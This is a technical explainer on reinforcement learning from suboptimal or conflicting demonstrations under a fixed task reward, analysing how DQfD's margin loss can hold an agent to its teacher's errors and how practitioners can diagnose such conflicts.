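# Suboptimal or conflicting demonstrations in reinforcement learning with a fixed task reward

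## A fixed reward, a set of demonstrations, and how they can disagree

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward, and training makes actions that lead to a high total reward more likely. Engineers often also give the agent demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or another program doing the same task. The reward and the demonstrations usually favor the same actions. When they disagree, the design of the training algorithm largely determines which one the agent follows.

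Suppose a delivery robot in a warehouse can reach the loading bay in four moves through a narrow aisle straight ahead, or in ten by turning left and going round the outside of the shelves. The reward is −1 for every move until the robot arrives, which is how *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets up shortest-path problems. The operator who records the demonstrations always drives round the outside because the aisle looks tight, but the reward doesn't depend on how tight the aisle is. The two therefore disagree from the first move, where the reward favours going straight ahead and the demonstrations favour turning left.

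### The quantities involved

A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment (here, the square the robot stands on), an *action* is one of the choices open to it there, and a *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes by assigning probabilities. The *task reward* is the number the environment returns after each action. Its designers fix it before training, and the learner never revises it. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, one run from start to finish, with each later reward shrunk by a *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

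$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the aisle has a return of about −3.44 and the outside route about −6.51.

The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return from taking it in a given state and following a stated policy afterwards, so the same action can have different Q-values under different policies. Suppose the robot turns left. If it then follows the operator all the way round, the Q-value of turning left is −6.51. If it instead acts as well as possible, it turns back at once and takes the aisle, six moves in all, and the Q-value is −4.69. Copying the operator for the whole trip therefore lowers the return by about 3.07, while copying only the first move lowers it by 1.25. A training rule that compares actions one state at a time under the best policy uses the smaller difference.

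The values under the best policy, $Q^*$, satisfy the *Bellman equation*, in which $s'$ is the state that follows $s$:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in the next state. The agent does not know $Q^*$. It keeps an estimate $Q$, usually a neural network, and improves it by reducing the *temporal-difference (TD) loss* on single recorded steps:

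$$L_{TD} = \left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

The target of this loss contains the agent's own estimate for the next state, so an error in that estimate spreads to the states before it. The loss does not depend on who chose the action $a$, so the method is *off-policy*. Murphy counts human demonstrations among the behaviour that off-policy methods can learn from. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) keeps the teacher's steps permanently in the *replay buffer*, the store of recorded steps, and lets the agent's newer steps overwrite only the agent's older ones.

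Many agents have two learned parts: a *critic*, which estimates values, and an *actor*, the policy that picks actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2017) describes a scheme that updates the actor's parameters in the direction given by the critic. Deep Q-learning has no separate actor; the agent takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value, apart from occasional random moves.

### Why anyone adds demonstrations

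If the reward defines success, demonstrations are not strictly necessary, but the reward can be hard to find without them. For many practical tasks, the most natural reward is a yes-or-no signal, such as whether a robot has grasped an object. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) likens searching for such a reward, in the extreme case, to looking for a needle in a haystack.

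*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) explains that when the first reward requires one exact sequence of $N$ actions, the time a random agent needs to find it grows exponentially in $N$. Its toy problem is a cliff path where one of the two actions at each step sends the agent over the edge and back to the start. A random walker needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to reach the end, or about a billion for a path of thirty states. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, random play earned a reward about once in half a million steps. In *First return, then explore* (2020), a simulated robot had to put an object on a particular shelf, and PPO, a standard algorithm at the time, found no reward in a billion frames.

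An agent in that position has no reason to prefer one action to another, so its search becomes a kind of random walk, as *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) describes for regions where the return is flat. The warehouse task has a milder version of this problem, because every move receives the same penalty until the robot first reaches its destination. One recorded success gives the agent what random search would take very long to find, and the survey *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines learning from demonstrations as a way to make exploration more efficient.

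Early mistakes can also be harmful. Hester and colleagues intended their algorithm, DQfD, for systems such as data centres, where no accurate simulator exists and the agent must learn on the real equipment, but logs of the previous controller are plentiful. DQfD outscored a comparable learner without demonstrations on 41 of 42 Atari games over the first million steps. The other learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up.

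### Learning with a given reward and without one

Two neighbouring fields use demonstrations without a given reward. *Imitation learning* copies the teacher. Its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, trains a policy by supervised learning to output the teacher's action in each recorded state. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations would be good behaviour. Mu and Su (2023) point out in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* that an agent that only copies cannot outperform its teacher. In the Atari experiments of Hester and colleagues, the imitation-only agent scored below its human teacher in every game.

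An imitation learner treats the ten-move route as correct. An inverse reinforcement learning method might infer from it, perhaps correctly, that the aisle carries a hidden penalty. A fixed task reward rules out that inference, because each move in the aisle loses one point whatever the operator thinks of it. We can call a demonstration worse than the best behaviour by a standard independent of the teacher only when the reward is fixed in this way.

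A method belongs to this setting only if the environment supplies the reward, even if it uses reinforcement learning. Mu and Su describe an algorithm called SQIL that runs ordinary off-policy learning on a buffer in which every demonstrated step has a reward of 1 and every other step a reward of 0, which makes it a form of imitation learning. Hester and colleagues call the setting with an environment reward Reinforcement Learning with Expert Demonstrations, a name they take from earlier work, although some demonstrators are not experts.

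### What counts as a disagreement

A *suboptimal demonstration* is one whose return over the whole episode is lower than the best achievable under the task reward. A *conflicting demonstration* shows, in at least one state, an action other than the best one under the task reward. The conflict can have any cause, such as a slip or a goal that the reward omits.

The operator's drive is both, but if the shelves have no other gap, the conflict is limited to the first three of its ten moves. Before each of those moves, the robot would do better to take the aisle or turn back towards it. After the third, the two ways are equally long, at seven moves each, so the operator's remaining seven actions are as good as any. An agent that discarded the whole recording would lose correct advice about most of the squares on it.

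Chance can make a recording's return a poor measure of the teacher's decisions. A teacher may choose the best action every time and still record a poor return because a box fell in the way. Another may take a bad gamble and win. Selecting recordings by return would discard the first teacher's recording and keep the second's.

Calling a teacher "suboptimal" also compares it with the best possible policy, but the learner may be much worse than that policy. In the experiments of Hester and colleagues, the human player was much better at Private Eye and Pitfall than the agent trained without demonstrations, and much worse at Breakout and Pong. Even a teacher that the agent will eventually surpass may be much better than the agent during the first hours of training.

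Both definitions refer to true values under the task reward. During training the agent has only its current estimates, and a demonstration can disagree with those without conflicting with the reward. Suppose the robot keeps a table of Q-values that all start at zero and trains it only on the operator's drives. The value of turning left settles at −1, because the target uses the highest estimate at the next square, where the untried actions are still at zero. The aisle is also untried, so its value stays at zero. The table therefore ranks the aisle above the operator's choice. That ranking happens to be correct, but it would be the same if the aisle were blocked.

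Hester and colleagues describe this failure in neural networks. Demonstrations cover a narrow part of the state space, and most actions there have no data to support their values. Q-learning updates toward the highest of these unsupported values and spreads them through the whole value function. A critic can also underrate the aisle because it has too little experience or too strong an imitation loss. Its estimate then matches the teacher's choice, and a real conflict goes unnoticed. Further training may not correct either error. Li notes that estimates can become unstable or diverge when off-policy data, function approximation (a network in place of a table) and targets built from the agent's own estimates are combined.

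### Four ways into training

Demonstrations can guide exploration, serve as replay data, initialize the policy or value function, or define an extra loss. Some of these uses can change the policy that training converges to, while others mainly change how long it takes to converge.

When demonstrations guide exploration, they affect which states the agent visits, but only the reward trains it. Salimans and Chen recorded one playthrough of Montezuma's Revenge, started each episode from a state near its end, and moved the starting point back as the agent improved. On the cliff path, this reduces the search from exponential to quadratic. In the game, the agent scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the recording, by picking up more diamonds. It also used a reappearing key that they had not known about. *Exploration-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Demonstration Guidance for Robot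 Control* (2020) instead uses demonstrations to choose actions. A model built from them acts in place of the policy wherever a second model predicts that it can give a good action, which happens mainly early in training.

Such guidance can still help when the demonstrations are few or incomplete. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) reduced the number of demonstration episodes and left gaps between the recorded points. Performance on a simulated walking robot generally declined only slightly, and the method could still beat baselines that had only the task reward. Guidance mainly affects how fast the agent learns. It can also change the behaviour the agent ends up with if exploration always stays close to the demonstrations, or if the guidance is a bonus that the agent can collect for its own sake.

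When demonstrations are used as replay data, the teacher's steps go into the buffer and the agent trains on them with the ordinary TD loss. Every step needs a reward, but Mu and Su warn that recordings may lack rewards or have rewards that differ from those of the present task. Tabular Q-learning converges to $Q^*$ regardless of who supplied the data, provided the learning rates are suitable and every action is explored enough. The operator's detour does no lasting harm in that case, because each of its ten moves is stored in the buffer with its penalty. Q-learning with a neural network has no such guarantee, even though its loss has no term that favours the teacher.

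The more common complaint about replay data is that it has too little effect. According to *How to Train Your Robot*, a value function needs both good and bad experience to learn which actions are desirable. If it is trained mostly on successes, it may learn that the demonstrated states are valuable but not how to reach them. Hester and colleagues compared four methods on two games, and the two that relied on the replay buffer without a supervised loss did much worse than the two that used such a loss.

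Behaviour cloning produces an *initial policy* before reinforcement learning begins. The Go program AlphaGo started from a network trained on 30 million expert moves, then improved through self-play. A value function can also start from demonstrations. In theory, the effect of the starting point should fade with training, but sometimes it fades too soon. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* warns that the heavy random exploration at the start of reinforcement learning can quickly destroy what the network learned from the teacher.

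Initialization mainly changes the speed of learning, but when exploration is weak it can also determine the result. Murphy notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust the actor directly towards higher return, are guaranteed to reach only a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. Suppose cloning leaves the warehouse robot with a probability of 0.0025 of making each move towards the short route, both in the aisle and elsewhere. It will drive all four squares by chance about four times in a hundred billion attempts. Nearly every time it enters the aisle, it turns back and finishes with a worse return than usual, so it learns to avoid the aisle.

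An *extra loss* is different in kind, because it changes what the agent optimizes. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), the actor follows the combined gradient

$$\lambda_1 \nabla J - \lambda_2 \nabla L_{BC}$$

where $J$ is the reinforcement learning objective, $L_{BC}$ is the squared distance between the actor's actions and the teacher's, and the two $\lambda$ are fixed weights. At a policy that maximizes the return smoothly, the first term is zero. The second is generally not zero where the teacher acts differently, so the actor moves away from the best policy and comes to rest where the two pulls balance. The paper itself states that this loss prevents the policy from improving significantly beyond the demonstrations.

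Mu and Su describe a related loss, POfD, which penalizes the agent when its distribution of visited states and actions differs from the teacher's. A fixed penalty like this can also move the optimum. The bias disappears only where the teacher and reward agree, or if the weight on the extra term falls to zero during training. Deep Q-learning has no separate actor to train by cloning, so Hester and colleagues use a margin loss that pushes the Q-value of the teacher's action above those of all other actions.

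## How the margin loss holds an agent to its teacher's errors

DQfD's margin loss can keep an agent choosing its teacher's action even after the agent has tried a better one and received a higher reward for it. This *lock-in* doesn't happen in every state or game, and whether it does depends mostly on how the algorithm samples and weights its data.

### How DQfD trains an agent

DQfD starts with the demonstrations alone. Hester and colleagues had a human play each Atari game between three and twelve times, which gave between 5,574 and 75,472 recorded steps per game. Before the agent took a single action, they ran 750,000 updates of its network on small batches of these steps. Each update reduces a weighted sum of four losses:

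$$L_{TD} + \lambda_1 L_{10} + \lambda_2 L_M + \lambda_3 L_W$$

$L_{TD}$ is the TD loss in a form that uses two copies of the network. The current network, with parameters $\theta$, picks the best action in the next state, and an older copy, with parameters $\theta'$, supplies the value of that action:

$$L_{TD} = \left(r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^{\max}; \theta') - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2, \qquad a^{\max} = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta)$$

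Splitting the two jobs reduces the upward bias of ordinary Q-learning. The algorithm refreshes the older copy every 10,000 updates.

$L_{10}$ is the same kind of squared error, but its target adds up ten recorded rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{9} r_{t+9} + \gamma^{10} \max_a Q(s_{t+10}, a)$$

With this target, a reward late in a recording reaches the earlier states after fewer updates.

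$L_M$ is the margin loss. With $a_E$ for the teacher's action in state $s$, it is

$$L_M = \max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

where $l$ is 0 for the teacher's action and 0.8 for every other action. Suppose the teacher's action has a Q-value of 2.0 and two others have 1.5 and 0.9. The largest term in the brackets is 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3, so the loss is 0.3. An update raises the 2.0 and lowers the 1.5, and it leaves the 0.9 alone because that action is already more than 0.8 behind. Once the teacher's action leads all the others by 0.8, the loss is zero and has no further effect. The reward appears nowhere in the formula.

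$L_W$ penalizes large network weights to limit overfitting to a small set of recordings. The published coefficients are $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 1$ and $\lambda_3 = 10^{-5}$.

After pre-training, the agent begins to play, choosing 1% of its moves at random. Its own steps join the permanently stored demonstrations, and every later batch can contain both. The TD losses apply to every step in a batch, but the margin loss applies only to the demonstrated steps, and its weight stays at 1 throughout training.

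Prioritized replay sets the mix of demonstrated steps and the agent's own. It draws each step with a probability proportional to $p^{0.4}$, where $p$ is the size of the step's last TD error plus a constant, which is 0.001 for the agent's own steps and 1.0 for demonstrations. If the network predicts one step of each kind perfectly, the demonstrated one is drawn about 16 times as often. The effect on learning is smaller than that factor suggests, because the algorithm also shrinks the updates from frequently drawn steps, and this correction grows to full strength during training. The rate at which DQfD sampled demonstrations levelled off in most games but rose in the hardest ones, such as Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge. The algorithm has no mechanism for phasing out the margin loss once the agent plays better than its teacher.

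### What the margin is for

Without the margin loss, the warehouse robot's Q-table had values of −1 for turning left and 0 for the untried aisle. At every square on the operator's route, the loss lowers the values of untried actions until they are at least 0.8 below the value of the operator's choice. The operator's next move then has the highest estimate at the next square, so the TD targets add up the real penalties along the drive. Turning left settles at −6.51, the correct value for following the operator's whole route. The aisle ends at −7.31 or lower, although its true value is −3.44.

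The loss has corrected the estimate for the recorded route by giving the aisle an estimate that isn't based on data. The new ranking would be right if something blocked the aisle, but the recordings alone can't show whether anything does.

Hester and colleagues removed the margin loss by setting $\lambda_2$ to 0 on two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. The agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss hurt the initial scores almost as much. They explain that the margin loss isn't enough on its own because it ranks the actions within a state but doesn't relate the values of one state to those of the next, and later TD learning needs values that are consistent across states.

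The margin loss takes a maximum over actions, so each update lowers the value of only one competing action, which is slow when there are many. *Policy learning in SE(3) action spaces* (2020) replaced it with a *strict* version that averages the penalty over every action within the margin. The two versions are identical when there are only two actions, but the strict one did significantly better than DQfD in large action spaces. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) credits the strict version with considerable gains on block-building tasks with sparse rewards. Enforcing the teacher's choice more strongly is an advantage only where that choice is the best action.

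### Slack for imperfect teachers

The researchers who developed the margin loss knew that it could be wrong. Kim, Farahmand and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from Limited Demonstrations*, began with a hard constraint: in every demonstrated state, the Q-value of the teacher's action must exceed all others by at least 1. They noted that this may be impossible to satisfy, and undesirable if the teacher is not optimal. So they gave each demonstration $i$ a *slack variable* $\xi_i \geq 0$, which measures how far the constraint is broken:

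$$Q(s_i, a_i) - \max_{a \neq a_i} Q(s_i, a) \geq 1 - \xi_i$$

The learner then minimizes its reinforcement learning loss plus $\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_i \xi_i$, where $m$ is the number of demonstrations, so each unit of slack adds $\alpha/m$ to the loss. A slack of 0.3 lets the lead of the teacher's action shrink to 0.7, and a slack above 1 lets another action score higher than the teacher's. Minimizing over the slack replaces each $\xi_i$ with a penalty, the *hinge loss* $\max(0,\, 1 - \text{lead})$, which is the margin loss with a margin of 1.

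In a simulated task of bringing a car to a target speed, Kim and colleagues set the margin loss's weight, $\alpha/m$, to 1 when the teacher was optimal and to 0.01 when it wasn't. With the lower weight, their agent performed well on 100 demonstrations from a teacher that acted at random half the time, although an agent that ignored the teacher's advice also coped. Their theoretical error bound also favours a low weight, with $\alpha$ going to zero, when reward data greatly outnumber demonstrations. A practitioner can only set the weight this way if they already have some idea of how good the teacher is.

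The exact formula in DQfD comes from Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations*. They too introduced slack because an optimal policy may violate the constraints when the expert is suboptimal. They also argued that the constraints and the reinforcement learning objective are compatible, because a near-optimal expert satisfies both. Their experiments used only near-optimal experts, whose policies they computed directly from the known rewards and dynamics of 100 randomly generated decision problems and a simulated highway. They set both the margin and the weight to 1.

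DQfD kept the penalty and the weight of 1. An agent can still break the constraint and incur the penalty, but the published algorithm applies the same penalty whether the demonstration is good or bad.

### Two actions, two stable outcomes

A very small problem shows when an agent will pay that price. The numbers here are the author's arithmetic, not a published result.

This example has one state and two actions, and the episode ends after one move. The teacher always takes an action that pays 0.5, and the other action pays 1.0. $Q_T$ is the estimated value of the teacher's action, and $Q_B$ is that of the better one. As in DQfD, each TD loss and the margin loss have a weight of 1, and the margin is 0.8. Demonstrations make up a fixed 10% of the training samples, and the agent moves at random 1% of the time. The example leaves out the penalty on network weights and the details of prioritized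 replay.

Let $f_T$ and $f_B$ be the fractions of all samples that show each action. Since the episode ends at once, both TD targets equal the reward, and the average loss is

$$L = 2 f_T (Q_T - 0.5)^2 + 2 f_B (Q_B - 1)^2 + 0.1 \max(0,\; Q_B + 0.8 - Q_T)$$

The factor 2 is there because the one-step and ten-step losses coincide. As long as the lead of the teacher's action is below 0.8, setting the derivatives to zero gives

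$$Q_T = 0.5 + \frac{0.1}{4 f_T}, \qquad Q_B = 1 - \frac{0.1}{4 f_B}$$

The margin loss makes the agent overestimate the value of the teacher's action and underestimate the value of the better action. The distortion is largest for the action that appears least often in the data.

**If the agent already prefers the teacher's action**, it tries the better one only by accident, on half of its random moves. Then $f_B = 0.9 \times 0.005 = 0.0045$ and $f_T = 0.9955$. The formula would put $Q_B$ at about −4.6, but the margin loss stops pushing when the lead reaches 0.8. The values therefore settle where $Q_B = Q_T - 0.8$. Substituting this into the two TD terms and minimizing gives

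$$Q_T = 0.9955 \times 0.5 + 0.0045 \times 1.8 \approx 0.51, \qquad Q_B \approx -0.29$$

At this point the TD losses pull $Q_B$ up with a slope of $4 \times 0.0045 \times 1.29 \approx 0.023$. The margin loss can push it down with a slope of up to 0.1, more than four times the slope needed to balance them.

**If the agent already prefers the better action**, it sees that action far more often: $f_B = 0.9 \times 0.995 = 0.8955$ and $f_T = 0.1045$. The formulas now give

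$$Q_T = 0.5 + \frac{0.1}{0.418} \approx 0.74, \qquad Q_B = 1 - \frac{0.1}{3.582} \approx 0.97$$

The agent ranks the actions correctly. The margin loss pushes against this ranking on every demonstrated sample and inflates the value of the teacher's action by almost half, but it can't reverse the order.

Both outcomes sustain themselves, because the agent's preference for either action leads it to produce data that maintains that preference. Pre-training determines which preference the agent starts with. It uses only demonstrations, so nothing raises the value of the better action. Starting from zero, the value of the teacher's action goes to 0.5 and that of the better action goes to −0.3. The agent therefore begins playing with the teacher's preference and keeps it.

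The agent that earns 0.5 per episode has a total loss of about 0.015, while the agent that earns nearly 1.0 has a higher loss, about 0.117, because it still violates the margin constraint. An engineer who compared the two runs by training loss would choose the worse one. In a longer task, the error would also spread to earlier states. States leading to this one take their targets from its highest Q-value, which is 0.51 when it should be 1.0, so the agent would undervalue any route through this state, even one that no teacher demonstrated.

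### What would release the agent

Subtracting one formula from the other gives the condition for escape. Write $p$ for the share of demonstrations among the samples. The agent keeps the teacher's action as long as the difference between the two rewards is less than

$$\frac{p\,\lambda_2}{4 f_T f_B}$$

With the numbers above, this limit is about 5.6, and the actual difference is 0.5. The table shows how much each setting would have to change, with the others fixed, for an agent to stop preferring the teacher's action.

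| Setting | In the example | Needed for release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the better action | 1.0 | above about 6.1 |
| Random moves | 1% | above about 12% |
| Weight of the margin loss | 1 | below about 0.09 |
| Share of demonstrations | 10% | below about 1% |
| Size of the margin | 0.8 | no positive value is small enough |

The last row may be surprising, because the size of the margin affects how wrong the value of the better action becomes but not whether the agent stays with the teacher's action. That depends on the weight and the share of demonstrations. With a margin of 0.1, $Q_B$ would be about 0.40 instead of −0.29, but still below $Q_T$. A sensible margin depends on the scale of the task. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019) used a similar loss to keep the values of forbidden actions below those of valid ones. It tied the margin mainly to the magnitude of the Q-values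 and chose 0.1 for rewards between 0 and 1.

Reducing the weight on the margin loss from 1 to 0.01, as Kim and colleagues did for suboptimal teachers, would make the agent switch to the better action, as long as it made enough random moves to learn about that action.

When the two rewards differ by less than about 0.27, the better outcome is no longer stable, and an agent that began with the right preference would drift back to the teacher's. Small errors by the teacher are therefore the hardest to unlearn. Each one loses the least reward, but a long task can contain many of them.

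The warehouse robot also falls within the limits. It has four actions at its first square, so it enters the aisle by accident on 0.25% of its moves there. If demonstrations supply 10% of the samples from that square, the reward difference would have to exceed about 11 before the robot stopped turning left. The difference is 3.07, so the robot could keep driving round the outside even if it had an exact estimate of the aisle's length.

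The example assumes that the teacher makes the same mistake every time. If demonstrations of the same state show different actions, their effects on the margin loss partly cancel, and the demonstrations of the better action also add evidence about its reward. In the two-action problem, the agent overcomes the teacher's mistake once about a quarter of the demonstrations show the better action. A consistent mistake is therefore more likely to mislead the agent than an occasional one. The effects can cancel only if states recur or the network treats similar states alike.

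### Tests with suboptimal teachers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) ran a test close to the warehouse problem. Their agent crosses a small grid of grass and water. Stepping into the water ends the episode, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. Only two paths lead to the goal, and discounting gives the shorter one a higher return. The demonstrations showed the longer path, and both DQfD and the researchers' own method, NAC, learned it. When the agents then practised in the environment, NAC found the shorter path, while DQfD stayed on the longer one.

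Gao and colleagues attribute the result to DQfD's imitation loss. That is plausible because no two actions in this grid can differ by more than 1 in value, well below the limit of 5.6 in the two-action problem. The agent also used a table of Q-values, so poor generalization by a neural network can't be the cause. But the experiment doesn't isolate the margin loss, because the paper reports no version of DQfD with that loss switched off after pre-training. It also doesn't give the number of runs for this test, the margin, the weight or the share of demonstrations. NAC draws its actions from a probability distribution, so it may have tried the shorter path more often. An agent that rarely explores could miss that path even without an imitation loss.

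*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) compared three teachers on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task: a fully trained agent, the same agent with 40% random actions, and an agent saved partway through training. Its version of DQfD kept the margin of 0.8 but dropped the ten-step loss and the penalty on network weights. This version solved the task quickly with the fully trained teacher. With the noisy teacher, it learned more slowly and ended at a lower score, so random errors do not reliably cancel out when states seldom repeat. It also did poorly with the partly trained teacher, whose errors were consistent.

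A second algorithm in the same study used the same margin loss but no pre-training. Instead, it queried the teacher for advice during training, in states where its own estimates were uncertain. Its scores with the partly trained teacher were close to its scores with the fully trained one. This would be expected if pre-training gives the agent a poor starting policy. But the two algorithms also received demonstrations of different states, so pre-training may not explain the whole difference.

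Imperfect teachers did not always hurt DQfD. In the main experiments of Chen and colleagues, all four teachers scored below the level that counted as solving their task. DQfD was tested with two network designs on each of four tasks, and it reached that level faster than an agent without demonstrations in five of the eight comparisons. It was slower in both comparisons on Lunar Lander. With one design, its median run took the full budget of 500,000 steps, compared with 260,000 for the agent without demonstrations. The researchers tuned the weight of the margin loss separately for each task. The best value was 1 for three of the tasks but 0.00001 for Cart-Pole, a pole-balancing task, so a weight of 1 is not a safe default for every task.

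In *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020) trained Lunar Lander agents on high-scoring demonstrations and gradually removed these from the batches. The large improvement came only after the demonstrations were gone, when scores dipped briefly and then rose far above the teacher's. The researchers concluded that keeping the demonstrations maintains a suboptimal policy that the agent is slow to escape. Removing a demonstration removes both its TD updates and its margin loss, so this result can't show which of the two had held the agent back.

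The same study found that DQfD earned more reward when trained on medium-scoring demonstrations than on high-scoring ones. Skrynnik and colleagues think this is because the medium-scoring demonstrations covered a wider range of states, which made the network less likely to overfit them through the margin loss. If they are right, the loss can harm an agent even when the teacher's actions are good, because the network memorizes those actions at the expense of more general behaviour. Choosing demonstrations by score alone could then reduce the agent's reward.

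### Why many agents still outplay their teachers

The margin loss does not always hold an agent to its teacher's errors. Hester and colleagues report that DQfD beat its human teacher's best demonstration in 14 of 42 Atari games and the worst in 29. (The 14 include Amidar, although DQfD's average in their results table, 2,325.0, is slightly below the best demonstration's 2,341.) In Breakout, DQfD averaged 308 points, against the human's best of 79. It also more than doubled the human's best score in Road Runner, where high scores depend on an exploit that the human never demonstrated.

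One reason is that the margin loss is applied only to demonstrated states. In a small grid, the agent returns to those states in every episode, and the two-action problem has no other states. An Atari agent plays for hundreds of millions of steps but has at most 75,472 demonstrated steps. Each episode also begins with up to 30 idle moves, which vary the starting position, so much of what the agent sees is not in any recording. The loss still affects the values of unrecorded screens, because the network gives similar values to similar images, but it doesn't directly oppose the agent's TD updates there.

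Another reason is the size of the rewards. The limit on the reward difference is fixed for given settings, but the differences in an Atari game can be large. Even on the logarithmic scale that DQfD used internally, a single reward of 100 points counts as about 4.6. When a wrong action loses the agent several such rewards, the difference can be enough to override a margin loss with a weight of 1.

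The Atari scores do not show that the margin loss was harmless, though. In 11 of the 13 games where the agent's tabulated average beats the best demonstration (all but Hero and James Bond), the comparison agent without demonstrations beat that demonstration too. So the agent mostly beat its teacher in games where the reward alone was enough to surpass a human of that standard. Across all 42 games, the agent without demonstrations had the higher final score in 22, although several of those differences are tiny.

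Video Pinball is the most suggestive case. The agent without demonstrations averaged 101,340 points, more than three times the human's best score of 32,420. DQfD averaged 19,123, which lies between the human's worst and best scores. An agent held to its teacher's play could well score in that range. But DQfD also differs from the comparison agent in other ways, including its pre-training, its permanent demonstrations and its penalty on network weights, and any of these could explain its lower score.

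In 13 games DQfD scored below even the worst demonstration. On Pitfall, for example, it averaged 57 points, while the human's worst game scored 3,662. Copying the teacher's errors doesn't alone explain this, because an agent that copied its teacher faithfully should do about as well as the teacher. Hester and colleagues note that in most games a network trained only to imitate could not reproduce all the human's choices, even on the recorded steps. They suggest that the human may have used information missing from the agent's input.

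The published ablation doesn't show how much the margin loss harms the agent. It covers only Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert, which Hester and colleagues chose because DQfD had set records there. In both games, the human's worst score was more than three times the agent's average, so favouring the human's choices could do little harm. The ablation also sets $\lambda_2$ to 0 from the beginning, which removes the loss's benefit during pre-training and makes any later harm hard to see. A fairer test would keep the margin loss for pre-training, switch it off when the agent begins to play, and compare final scores in games such as Video Pinball, Breakout and Pong, where an agent without demonstrations can outplay the human.

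## Finding the source of a disagreement and deciding which signal to follow

An agent that keeps to its teacher's route may be stuck repeating an error, or it may be avoiding a danger that the reward leaves out. The training curve can look the same in both cases, but three checks help to tell them apart. Rescoring the demonstrations comes first because it takes little effort and because a fault in the reward would make the other two checks misleading.

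### Scoring the demonstrations with the agent's own reward

The check is to compute every demonstration's return with the exact reward the agent will train on. The on-screen score isn't enough because training code often clips or rescales rewards before the agent receives them. It also discounts rewards and may end episodes early. Any of these changes can make a good demonstration look bad.

In the Atari game Private Eye, some actions earn 25,000 points and others earn 10. The original deep Q-network, DQN, clipped all rewards to 1, so the two counted the same. A human who ignores the 10s on the way to the 25,000 is playing well, but under the clipped reward the same player seems to be throwing points away. Hester and colleagues blamed clipping for many of the games in which their human outscored DQN. They replaced it with a logarithmic scale:

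$$r_{agent} = \text{sign}(r)\,\log(1 + |r|)$$

A reward of 25,000 now counts as about 10.1 and a reward of 10 as about 2.4. This ranks single rewards correctly but can still rank sums of rewards wrongly.

| Reward used | One reward of 25,000 | Five rewards of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Game points | 25,000 | 50 |
| Clipped to 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Log scale | 10.13 | 11.99 |

Discounting makes the problem worse. Hester and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per action. Suppose the agent must choose between 10 points now and 25,000 later. On the log scale, the 10 points are worth more if the larger reward is over 143 actions away, which is less than ten seconds of play. With unscaled points, the larger reward would be worth more up to 778 actions away.

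Conflicts of this kind are false, because the teacher agrees with the game's own scoring and only the rescaled reward differs. The remedy is to change the scaling, not the weight on the demonstrations. In Private Eye, clipping was one obstacle and finding the large rewards was another. The comparison agent without demonstrations also trained on log-scaled rewards, but it averaged 154 points, while the human's worst game scored 70,375.

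Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, but it can change whether a DQfD agent finds that policy, because the margin loss doesn't grow with the rewards. In the two-action problem, the better action's reward is 0.5 higher than that of the teacher's action, but the difference must be about 5.6 for the agent to choose the better action. Multiplying all the rewards by 12 would raise the difference to 6, which is enough.

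Adding a constant to every reward is riskier, because episodes differ in length. If the warehouse robot received 2 extra points per move, each move would earn +1. The ten-move route would then return 6.51 and the four-move route 3.44, so the operator's detour would look better and the check would miss a real conflict.

Faults in the environment's code can also corrupt the reward. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) found that the Atari emulator sends a reward of −1 million when the score in Asterix reaches 1 million, and that Video Pinball and Defender have the same fault. As a result, an agent playing Asterix almost perfectly appeared to collapse. *First return, then explore* describes the fault in Montezuma's Revenge. Rescoring the demonstrations of Hester and colleagues would not have caught it, because their human demonstrator never scored above 34,900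 in any of these four games. Rescoring checks only what the teacher did, so logging large negative rewards during training is also useful.

### Training without the demonstrations, or without their loss

The next check is to train an agent on the same reward, for the same number of steps, with no demonstrations. If it outscores the best demonstration, ordinary exploration can find better behaviour under that reward. The clearest case in the results of Hester and colleagues is Video Pinball, where the agent without demonstrations far outscored both the human and DQfD.

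A low score is much less informative. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent without demonstrations averaged 0.1 points, which shows only that its exploration failed. The human's play could still be suboptimal, and the agent that Salimans and Chen trained beat its demonstration in that game.

Someone should also watch the agent play, because a higher return could come from greater skill or from an *exploit*, a way of collecting reward that the designers did not intend.

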